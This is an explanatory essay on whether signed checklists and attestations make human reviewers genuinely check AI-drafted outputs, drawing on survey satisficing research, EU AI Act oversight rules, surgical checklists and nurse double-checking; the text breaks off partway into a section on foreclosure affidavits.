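# Do structured attestations make human reviewers of AI outputs evaluate them?

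## What a structured attestation is and what it should change

A structured attestation is a set of fixed questions about an AI output that a named reviewer must answer and sign before anyone uses the output. Companies and public bodies now let AI systems draft letters, code, diagnoses and decisions, and many have a person review the drafts before use. The attestation sets out what that person must vouch for, but it does not guarantee that they examine the output.

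The fixed questions, the requirement to answer them and the signature serve different purposes. The questions direct attention, so everyone who reviews a payment letter has to consider the amount, including people who would never have thought of it. Software usually enforces the requirement by holding the output back until every question has an answer. The signature ties the answers to a person whom a manager, an auditor or a court can later find.

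A structured attestation without one or more of its set questions, compulsion and signature is a more familiar tool. An approve button is compulsory and logs who clicked, but it asks no questions, so a click could follow an hour's study or a glance. In a free-text review, reviewers choose what to write, which is harder to fake than a tick but much harder to compare across reviewers. A checklist used only as a memory aid has questions but no compulsion or signature. A programmer who runs through a private list before releasing code owes nobody the answers and gains nothing from a false tick. If the same list becomes compulsory and must be signed, the programmer has a reason to tick the boxes that is unrelated to the work, because ticking them releases the output.

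Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose an unusually demanding form of attestation for accountants. The accountant records an independent estimate, sees the AI's output with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and signs a rationale for the advice accepted and rejected. Huang et al. treat the requirement that a responsible human sign as a constraint on the design. They treat whether the procedure improves judgement as an empirical question, and they have not yet tested it on accountants at work.

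### A test for evaluation

From here on, "evaluation" means review in which the reviewer's answers depend on the output. The test is whether the answers would have differed had the output been faulty. A reviewer who would have ticked the same boxes for a wrong letter as for a right one has not evaluated the letter, even if every tick is true.

Ritual compliance means completing the required form without doing the checking it describes. It fails the test, but careful review can fail too. A conscientious reviewer may read every line of a letter and still be unable to notice that the amount is wrong, because the correct figure is in a file the reviewer cannot open. The reviewer would give the same answer about the amount whether it was right or wrong. The test concerns whether the answers depend on the output, and effort is only one of the things that make them do so.

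An invented insurer makes this concrete. Each of its reviewers signs off 120 AI-drafted claim letters a day, of which 6 (5%) contain a serious error, such as a wrong payment or a refusal that rests on the wrong clause of the policy. Under each letter are five boxes. The reviewer confirms that:

- the facts match the file
- the letter applies the policy clause correctly
- the amount is correct
- the tone is suitable
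- the letter is safe to send

A reviewer who will not tick a box sends the letter back for redrafting, which counts as flagging it.

Suppose that a reviewer ticks every box on every letter without reading any of them. All six faulty letters go out, but the reviewer's verdict is still right on 114 letters out of 120, or 95%. If each serious error makes both "safe to send" and one of the first four boxes false, then 12 of the day's 600 ticks are false and 98% are true.

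So the share of correct verdicts is close to useless as a measure of reviewing. Two other numbers do the work. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a reviewer flags. Here is a day's work by a colleague who does compare letters with files, imperfectly:

| | Faulty letters (6) | Sound letters (114) |
|---|---|---|
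| Reviewer flags the letter | 3 caught | 6 false alarms |
| Reviewer signs the letter | 3 missed | 108 rightly passed |
| Share flagged | Catch rate: 50% | False-alarm rate: 5% |

This reviewer judges 111 letters correctly, fewer than the reviewer who read nothing. A manager who ranked the two by correct verdicts would wrongly reward the one who didn't read the letters.

Evaluation shows in the gap between the two rates. If a reviewer's answers have nothing to do with the letter, faulty and sound letters are equally likely to come back, and the rates are equal. It does not matter how many letters the reviewer flags, as a comparison of four habits makes plain (the figures for random flagging are averages):

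| Reviewer's habit | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Gap | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 95% |
| Flags one letter in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 86% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 5% |
| Compares letters with files | 50% | 5% | 45 points | 92.5% |

A supervisor who worries about rubber-stamping will often look for reviewers who never send anything back. The random flagger would pass that check by sending back a dozen letters a day at random.

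The gap is strong evidence of evaluation, but not quite proof. If long letters were more often wrong, a reviewer who returned every long letter would show some gap, even though changing the amount in a letter would not change their decision. The gap may also differ from box to box. A reviewer can judge a letter's tone by reading it but has to open the claim file to check the amount, so the same person may evaluate the tone and tick the box for the amount without checking it.

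### Automation bias

Some reviewers fail the test because they trust the machine, not because they treat the review as a formality. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without enough checking, and it is much older than language models. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is well documented in aviation and that psychologists understand it mainly as misplaced attention. The suspected causes include tiredness, poor training, heavy workload, complex tasks, screen design and whether the person is accountable for the outcome.

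At the insurer, a reviewer with automation bias might read the letter, find it fluent and well organised, and never open the file. The completed form would be identical to one from a colleague who read nothing, but the remedies may well differ. A reminder that the system makes mistakes could help the reviewer who trusts it too much, but it is hard to see what it would do for the colleague who is clearing a queue. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly distinguishes "substantive" review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, from "ceremonial" sign-off. It reports repeated warnings in the research literature that substantive review decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or when the output is fluent enough.

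People sometimes make the opposite error and trust an algorithm less than a human adviser even when the algorithm is more accurate. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Huang and colleagues cite experiments that found it in accounting, and they warn that a checkpoint meant to curb deference could also encourage people to reject sound advice. In the insurer example, automation bias keeps the catch rate low and algorithm aversion raises the false-alarm rate. If a form frightened reviewers into returning half of all letters at random, they would catch three faulty letters a day on average but also return 57 sound ones.

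When 95% of letters are sound, a reviewer who evaluates them well will sign nearly all of them, so accepting the AI's draft is not in itself a sign of bias.

### Why organisations want such forms

Organisations want the questions in an attestation to make reviewers think, to make somebody accountable for the result, and to produce evidence for an auditor. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe working with a bank to turn the EU's technical requirements for high-risk AI into a toolkit of 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for developers of recruitment software. They say the questions are meant to gather evidence of compliance and encourage reflection. The toolkit applies to the design of a whole system rather than to single outputs, but a claims department that writes five boxes for its reviewers has much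 the same two aims.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) asked its referees to use a standard assessment form where it applied. It defines a "human-accountable assessment" as a report whose final judgement belongs to an identifiable reviewer who has checked the mathematics deeply enough to support that judgement. A signature line makes a reviewer responsible for the judgement but can't ensure that they checked the mathematics.

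*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues for keeping records in AI-produced research, where software will do most of the checking. A passing check certifies the item the software checked, which may not be what the author claimed. A human therefore has to stay involved, and readers need to know which part of the work the human did.

A reviewer can tick every box without reading anything. The file will still be complete, with 600 ticks and a signature that makes somebody answerable, and an auditor won't be able to tell from it that the reviewer gave the work no thought. An organisation can therefore get most of what it wanted from the form even if reviewers catch no errors, which partly explains how such a form could survive for years without anyone noticing that it does not work. Huang and colleagues say of their own protocol that an auditable process can still produce poor judgements,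 and that its burden may outweigh its benefits.

### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists among the high-risk uses software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating borrowers, along with safety components in products, for instance in robot-assisted surgery. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

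- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not prescribe a form or a signature. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

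The clause on automation bias requires the provider only to make awareness of the bias possible, not to show that the bias has shrunk. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice. They reject that reading because the article requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing is not effective. They also find the duty misplaced, because it falls expressly on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and training.

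Enforcement would be hard on any reading. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a single decision rarely shows that bias was at work, and for many decisions there is no agreed correct outcome for comparison. The insurer's form has the first problem too, because one signed letter shows nothing about the person who signed it. Measuring how often a signer catches faults requires a series of letters, including some with known faults.

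None of these oversight duties applies yet. Recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses in the Act's Annex III would have come under Articles 14 and 26 on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The reasons given in its preamble are delays with standards and national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The duty in Article 4 to take measures that support the AI literacy of staff does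 apply as of December 2026, but the July amendment clarified that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of literacy.

The invented insurer would probably stay outside Article 14 even in 2028. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Act's only insurance-specific high-risk use is risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and a claim letter does not assess risk or set prices. Europe's actuarial association, AAE (2025), points out that automated claims handling may still pose significant risks. Ordinary insurance law governs claims handling, and the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2025), includes record-keeping and human oversight in its opinion on how that law applies to AI.

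Data-protection law may matter more to this insurer today. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract. The EU's Court of Justice, in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even where a person had real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. By the same reasoning, a refusal might still count as an automated decision even if a reviewer ticked five boxes without reading them and signed the letter.

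## Why people answer questions without doing the work

Survey researchers have long questioned people who have little reason to think hard, and they get back complete questionnaires in which some answers mean nothing. The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who argued in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) that when a good answer would take substantial effort, some people give one that is merely good enough, which he called satisficing.

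The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for people's habit of settling for a satisfactory solution when finding the best one would take too much effort. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) trace Krosnick's theory to Simon's idea that people have limited cognitive resources and try to use as little effort as they can. This is often sensible. Someone who sells a bicycle to the first decent bidder loses a few euros but saves days of waiting. But when people save effort on a questionnaire, the bad answers rarely harm them. If a claims reviewer skips the file to save a few minutes, the customer may get the wrong payment.

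### Four steps behind one tick

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided the work of answering an attitude question into four steps: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them and selecting an answer. Krosnick's theory uses the same four. A reviewer at the insurer who faces the box "the amount is correct" needs them too:

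1. **Understand.** Decide what "correct" covers. It might mean that the amount matches the repair invoice, or that it also respects the policy limit and the excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears).
2. **Retrieve.** Open the claim file and find the invoice, the limit and the excess.
3. **Judge.** Work out what the insurer owes and compare it with the letter.
4. **Select.** Tick the box if the figures agree, or leave it empty and send the letter back.

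Suppose the invoice is for €2,400, the excess is €300 and the letter offers €2,400. A reviewer who starts out thinking "correct" means "matches the invoice" can open the file, compare the figures carefully and still tick the box for a payment that is €300 too high.

Retrieval is the step that differs most from answering a survey. A survey respondent searches memory, which takes seconds, while the reviewer has to leave the letter, open another system and read documents, and so has far more work to skip.

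### Weak and strong satisficing

In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four steps but cuts them short. The reviewer opens the file, sees €2,400 on the invoice and stops before reaching the page with the excess. In strong satisficing, the person skips retrieval and judgement. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) describes a respondent who reads the question superficially and looks in its wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to pick and defend. The insurer's box supplies that cue because its text already states that the amount is correct.

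Krosnick treats careful answering and strong satisficing as the ends of a continuum, and where a reviewer falls on it affects which errors they catch. A reviewer who glances at the invoice will probably notice that a letter offers €24,000 on a €2,400 claim, but will miss that the excess wasn't deducted. A reviewer who never opens the file will miss both errors, unless the letter contradicts itself.

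The theory predicts several distinct behaviours, and most have a counterpart in review work:

| In a survey | On the insurer's form |
|---|---|
| Choosing the first reasonable answer in a list | Stopping at the first figure in the file that matches the letter |
| Agreeing with whatever statement the question makes (acquiescence) | Ticking a box because it states that something is true |
| Preferring to keep things as they are | Letting the AI's draft stand |
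| Rating every item the same (straightlining) | Ticking all five boxes as a block |
| Saying "don't know" | Choosing "not applicable" or passing the letter to a supervisor, if the form allows it |
| Answering at random | Flagging letters at random |

Krosnick's 1991 paper classed the first two as weak satisficing and the rest as strong, according to *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review of the research that followed. By 1999, Krosnick also accepted that people may agree with a statement without thinking about it at all.

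Survey researchers can often tell these habits apart, but not from the insurer's form. A reviewer who agrees with each statement, keeps the draft or answers in a block will tick all five boxes, and so will one who carefully reviews a sound letter.

It is also unclear how far people choose to satisfice. Krosnick's wording suggests that they decide to save effort, whereas Roberts and colleagues point to research on judgement in which mental shortcuts are more or less automatic. If they are right, some reviewers who satisfice will sincerely believe they checked, so asking them whether they did will not help much.

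### How difficulty, ability and motivation combine

Krosnick proposed that satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Roberts and colleagues give the formula:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights for how much each condition counts. The ratio can exceed 1, so it makes more sense as an index of the pull towards satisficing than as a probability. Because the conditions multiply, a loss of motivation raises the index more for harder checks. In an invented example with every weight set to 1, checking the tone has a difficulty of 1, checking the amount has a difficulty of 4, and the reviewer's ability is 2. If motivation falls from 2 to 1, the index rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for the tone and from 1 to 2 for the amount. The increase is four times as large for the amount,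 whereas it would be the same for both boxes if the conditions were added.

**Difficulty**, in Krosnick's account, depends on how hard it is to interpret the question and to find and combine the information needed, as well as on the pace and any distractions. The insurer's reviewers should therefore catch fewer errors in the amount and the policy clause, which they have to check against the file, than in the tone. Showing the invoice and the policy beside the letter should then help them catch a larger share of the errors in the amount, even if their ability and motivation stay the same.

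The nearest survey evidence comes from questions about money. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that people gave round numbers more often when the information was harder to retrieve and combine, and less often when they used records. That fits the prediction, but round numbers don't reliably indicate carelessness. *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys* (2014) concluded that for some questions rounding may reflect more thought and produce better data.

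**Ability** covers skill at complex mental work, practice in thinking about the topic and having already formed a judgement about it. An experienced claims handler should therefore catch more errors than a new recruit, especially in the policy clause, where knowing the exclusions makes the comparison easier.

**Motivation** depends on whether a person enjoys thinking, cares about the topic and believes the answers will have useful consequences, and it falls as the person tires. Because that belief matters, reviewers who send letters back and see them corrected should check more thoroughly than colleagues whose letters come back unchanged. By the formula, the difference should be larger for the amount than for the tone.

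The formula treats the three conditions as separate, but they may not be. An address to survey researchers, *Presidential Address. Far From Ordinary Questions*, draws attention to how difficult questions affect people's motivation to answer them. If a box is so hard to check that reviewers lose motivation, they become more likely to skip the work both because it is difficult and because they are less motivated to do it.

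### What the early tests found

The first tests used questions about raising children. In 1984 the General Social Survey, a long-running interview survey of American adults, varied the order of a list of desirable qualities in a child. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used this experiment to test predictions about which answers the order would favour. Krosnick later counted the 1987 study among those in which people who read a list favoured the choices near the top, and people with weaker cognitive skills did so more.

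*Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987), a methodological report on the 1980 survey, tested a different behaviour. It took rating everything alike as the sign of satisficing. The survey interviewed 1,468 adults and asked a random third of them to rate the importance of 13 qualities, such as honesty, good manners and obedience, on a five-point scale. Among 468 people in that third, 9.8% gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and a further 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two.

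People with less education varied their ratings less. The average variance of a person's ratings was 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. Across individuals, education and variance had a clear but modest correlation of 0.25.

Krosnick and Alwin's prediction about motivation was not supported. They expected parents to differentiate more than people without children, because the topic matters more to parents, but found no significant difference. On an alternative measure, parents differentiated slightly less. They suggested that being a parent might be too crude a measure of caring about the question, that caring might not matter, or that people deeply involved in parenting might sort the qualities into fewer categories.

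Uniform ratings are an imperfect sign of low effort, because someone who rates all 13 qualities as extremely important may mean it, and there is no record to check the answer against. Krosnick and Alwin supported their reading by dropping uniform raters in stages. They first dropped people who gave all 13 qualities the same rating, and by the last stage they had dropped everyone who gave at least eight the same rating, more than 40% of the sample. The correlation between valuing self-direction and valuing conformity hardly changed at the first stage, but by the last it had moved from −0.12 to −0.47, closer to what researchers find when people have to rank the qualities. This is suggestive, but removing uniform raters would lower the correlation somewhat whatever their reasons for rating uniformly.

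*Satisficing in surveys* (Krosnick, Narayan and Smith, 1996) extended the test to several behaviours. According to Krosnick's summary of the results, people with weaker cognitive skills or less schooling were more prone to order effects, to agreeing with statements and to rating everything alike. This supported the theory because it offered one explanation for habits that researchers had previously explained separately. But the results concern only one condition, ability, and schooling is associated with other things that could affect answers, including how readily a person defers to an interviewer.

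Krosnick reports that order effects and the tendency to agree were no stronger among people who found an issue unimportant, felt weakly about it or were unsure of their opinion. Order effects on rating scales were also no larger when interviewers read faster or when the questions came later in the questionnaire.

People put more effort into their answers when they were observed. *Telephone Versus Face to Face Interviewing* (Holbrook, Green and Krosnick, 2003) used three national experiments and found more satisficing on the telephone than in person. *The impact of no opinion response options on data quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues) found that more people chose "no opinion" when they answered secretly than when they answered aloud. Krosnick explains the telephone results by saying that people feel more accountable face to face, although a telephone call differs from a visit in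 other ways too. For the insurer, this hints that telling reviewers how much customers depend on accurate letters may achieve less than having them expect somebody to look at their work.

### Three decades of mixed results

Roberts and colleagues reviewed 141 articles published between 1987 and 2015. Task difficulty significantly affected at least one sign of satisficing in 58 of the 78 articles that examined it (74%), motivation in 39 of 57 (68%) and ability in 39 of 64 (61%). These counts include effects in the wrong direction. The evidence was weaker for the multiplication in Krosnick's formula, since only half of the 64 articles that looked at more than one condition reported any interaction between them. The claim that low motivation does the most damage on the hardest boxes is therefore a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it.

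Support also varied with the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Articles | With an effect the theory predicts | With an effect that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Rating everything alike | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |

Of the habits discussed here, rating everything alike and agreeing with statements are the most similar to ticking five boxes in a row. People certainly do both, but the evidence that difficulty, low ability and low motivation cause them is weaker than it is for the other habits. Roberts and colleagues suggest that personal and cultural habits of agreeing also play a part, and that researchers measured these behaviours in too many different ways to get consistent results. If habit matters a great deal, an insurer could make the checking easier and its staff more motivated, and they could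 still tick every box without checking.

According to the review, researchers who find no effect usually conclude that satisficing did not occur in that setting, and seldom that the theory is wrong. Few measure satisficing directly. Most infer it from patterns in the answers, which makes the theory hard to refute, because any counter-example could be a case where people happened to be trying.

### From surveys to data labelling

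Labelling data for AI models falls somewhere between answering a survey and reviewing a letter. Labellers look at an image or a piece of text and choose from fixed answers, often for pay and often hundreds of times. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue in *Position* (2024) that findings about survey respondents should apply to labellers too. They acknowledge that labellers, unlike most survey respondents, judge something other than themselves and repeat the same task. Both differences make labelling more like the insurer's review.

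Their clearest evidence is an experiment by Kern and colleagues, who had people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Some labellers answered both questions on one screen, and others on separate screens. Those who used separate screens applied both labels more often, as survey research on tick-all-that-apply questions would predict, and models trained on their labels performed better on several measures. The improvement in the models is stronger evidence than the increase in labels, because the extra labels may be wrong. Even so, there was no record that could settle whether a given tweet was hateful.

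In another experiment, half the labellers could answer "don't know". Fewer than 3% of them did so, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. This result did not support the worry from surveys that people will use such an option to avoid work. An insurer that adds a "cannot tell" option therefore need not assume that reviewers will misuse it in this way, although reviewers with a queue to clear might treat it differently.

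The closest parallel to reviewing AI output is pre-labelling, in which a person is asked whether a label suggested by software is correct. This saves time, but Eckman and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias can lead labellers to leave errors in place. A similar problem occurs in surveys without any AI, where people tend to say that their answer from an earlier round still applies when interviewers remind them of it. Some apparent trust in the machine may therefore be a general reluctance to change an existing answer.

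Eckman and colleagues present most of their claims about labelling as hypotheses. They note that labelling researchers have documented over-trust but have not worked out whether incentives, deference to authority or mental shortcuts make it stronger. In a later talk, Eckman (2025) advised people who collect labels to pay adequately, simplify the instructions and test them before use. This is sensible advice for dealing with low motivation and high difficulty, whichever mechanism turns out to matter.

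### Where reviewers differ from respondents

The prediction about difficulty carries over best from surveys to review. It has the most support in the survey literature, and reviewers who are paid still have to open a file to see what it contains. Retrieving information also takes reviewers longer than it takes survey respondents, so difficulty can have a larger effect on their answers.

Skipping the work does more harm in review than in a survey. Respondents who answer an opinion question lazily can still draw on their own attitudes, so their answers may be close to the truth. Krosnick reports that when researchers press people who first claimed to have no opinion, the opinions they then give are valid and predictive. A reviewer has no information about the amount in the day's seventy-third letter until they open the file, so a tick made without opening it reflects only the expectation that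 most letters are fine.

Surveys can also tolerate some careless answers because researchers average thousands of responses. Vriesema and Gehlbach (2019), in *Assessing survey satisficing*, examined a survey of 409,721 American school students and found that satisficing was common but affected data quality less than they had expected. Each claim letter, however, goes to one customer based on one reviewer's ticks, so there are no other responses to offset a careless review.

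Because 95% of the letters are sound, the insurer's reviewers soon learn that ticking every box is nearly always right. Respondents to an opinion survey can't learn this, because the survey has no correct answers and gives no feedback. Reviewers should therefore be more inclined than survey respondents to give uniform answers, although we can't tell from survey data how much more. Flagging a problem also creates work that ticking avoids, and survey researchers have seen people change their answers to avoid extra work, which they call motivated misreporting.

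Pay and accountability could weaken or reverse the prediction about motivation. Most survey respondents are volunteers who lose nothing by answering badly, while a reviewer can lose a job. Whether that risk makes reviewers check more depends on what the employer can see. If managers count letters per hour and completed forms, a reviewer who skips the file looks more productive than one who reads it. If managers punish only the errors that customers complain about, a frightened reviewer may flag anything doubtful and send it back without investigating, which would be a form of strong satisficing. A bored reviewer also has to finish signing the day's 120 letters, while a bored volunteer can hang up or refuse the next survey.

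Ability should be a weaker predictor of who skips the work among reviewers than among the public, because survey researchers mostly measure it by education, which varies far more across a national sample than across a trained claims department. Experience makes reviewers better at checking a file, but it could also give them more reasons not to open it. Krosnick counts a ready-made judgement as an advantage because a respondent who already holds an opinion can simply report it. A claims handler with ten years' service also has ready-made judgements, such as that the system always gets windscreen claims right. Even if that is true in general, the handler still has to read a particular letter to know whether it has left out the excess.

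## What compulsory sign-offs did in hospitals, lending and courts

Surgical teams, nurses, bank employees and lawyers, unlike survey respondents, can lose a job, a licence or a court case if they falsely confirm that somebody did a check. Researchers and government investigators have sometimes compared these confirmations with what people actually did.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud. The team stops before the anaesthetic ("sign in"), before the first incision ("time out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign out"). For some items, the team reports a fact that someone can check, such as whether the oxygen monitor works. For others, answering is itself the task, as when everyone gives their name and role.

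*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. In-hospital deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

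Teams also did more checking. The researchers tracked six safety steps, including giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision and counting the sponges at the end. Teams took all six steps for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it, so more than four in ten patients still missed at least one. Data collectors watched 37.5% of the operations, and clinical teams filled in data sheets for the rest. Adjusting for whether an observer was present did not change the result, although unobserved teams still knew that they were in a study.

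Along with the checklist, each hospital had a local investigator leading the project, support from management and training for staff. The researchers began by telling each local investigator where the hospital's practice fell short. Before the trial, only two of the eight hospitals routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud in the operating room, and none held formal team briefings. The checklist therefore introduced work that many teams had not been doing.

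Ontario provided a test on a far larger scale when it adopted a policy of universal checklist use and made hospitals publish how often they complied. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals:

| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
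| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Source of the outcomes | Data collectors who followed the patients | Administrative health records |

The Ontario differences were small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ranged from about 20% lower to 3% higher. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with a reduction close to the halving in the earlier trial.

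One explanation is that Ontario's patients were already fairly safe, so there was less harm to prevent. The eight-hospital trial offers some support for this. In its four high-income hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. But complications in the same hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, so a low starting risk can't fully explain Ontario's result.

The studies' designs may explain part of the gap. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time could have inflated the effect. Ontario's administrative records probably missed complications that a full-time data collector would have found, and three months may be too short for a team to learn a new routine.

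In *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape offered a simpler explanation, that the teams had probably not really used the checklist. Urbach and colleagues could not test this because they had the hospitals' reports of compliance but no observations from the operating rooms. Observers elsewhere have repeatedly found what Leape suspected.

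For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012), observers watched 142 operations at a children's hospital. According to the hospital's records, teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist every time. But the observers saw them perform an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team performed all 13. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced and explained the checklist.

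Colorado's hospitals likewise reported that using a checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations that trained staff recorded at ten of these hospitals. Only 71% of the observers reported that physicians took an active part, and 9% reported that most of the team did not pay attention. Teams seldom discussed the expected blood loss or the anaesthetist's concerns, items that somebody has to think about before answering.

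Teams also start checklists more reliably than they finish them. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, found that teams began the checklist in more than 90% of cases but performed the final step, the sign-out, less than half the time. Vogts, Hannam and colleagues observed 100 operations at a New Zealand hospital for *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist*. Teams held the sign-in in 99 of them, the time-out in 94 and the sign-out in 2, according to *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit*. A likely reason is that the surgeon is waiting to start at the time-out, but by the sign-out the operation is over and people have other things to do.

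Hospitals can improve poor adherence. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised checklist adherence from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. When the hospital first adopted the checklist, it expected surgeons to lead it but didn't specify their role. It later had staff adapt the checklist to their own work, defined what each item meant and set a standard procedure for going through it. This supports the view that implementation matters, but the figures count items performed and don't show how many errors the teams caught.

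### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. The record then lists two people as having verified the patient, the drug and the dose, but it doesn't show whether the second nurse checked any of these independently.

Suppose a doctor orders 5 milligrams per kilogram for a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The first nurse misreads the weight as 28 kilograms and prepares 140 milligrams instead of 90. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the weight, calculates 90 and notices the discrepancy. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse says, "That's 140 milligrams, do you agree?" and the second looks at the syringe, which does contain 140 milligrams. The record would show the same two names after either check.

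Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, measured how often each happened. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find the errors. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

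| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

An auditor who counted completed checks would have put compliance above 93%. Yet where the rules required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison is imprecise because few doses went without a double-check. Only 36 checks were independent, far too few to show whether independence helps, so the result applies mainly to the primed checks that the rule produced.

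For another 1,577 doses, double-checking was optional, and nurses did it for 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a double-check, a statistically significant difference. Nurses may have asked for a check when they had a real doubt, which would have given the colleague a real question to answer. Careful nurses may also both ask for more checks and make fewer errors, in which case the checks would account for less of the difference.

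The wider evidence is inconclusive for much the same reason. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review did not define independent checking or look at whether nurses did it. The intensive-care study itself did find a 30% lower risk of omitted doses on prescriptions that staff had double-checked.

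A simulation can measure the catch rate directly because the organisers know which errors they planted. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted errors. Between 55% and 63% of participants noticed each of several errors, such as an expired drug or a wristband that did not match the patient's record. The median participant performed one of the seven double-check items. Nearly half checked the dosage, but fewer than 30% did any other item. Staff therefore caught many errors without the double-check, but around 40% missed a wristband mismatch that they could have found by comparing two names.

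*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten the procedure, lists interruptions, high workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check is unnecessary. These are close to the conditions that Krosnick expected to produce satisficing in surveys, although on a ward the lack of a free colleague can make a proper check impossible, not just tiresome.

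### Foreclosure affidavits

In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a mortgage company had to go to court to repossess a home. An employee usually swore in an affidavit, a written statement under oath, that the company held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments. The employee generally also swore to having personally reviewed the account and to knowing the amount due. Judges decided most of these cases without a trial, so they relied heavily on the affidavits.

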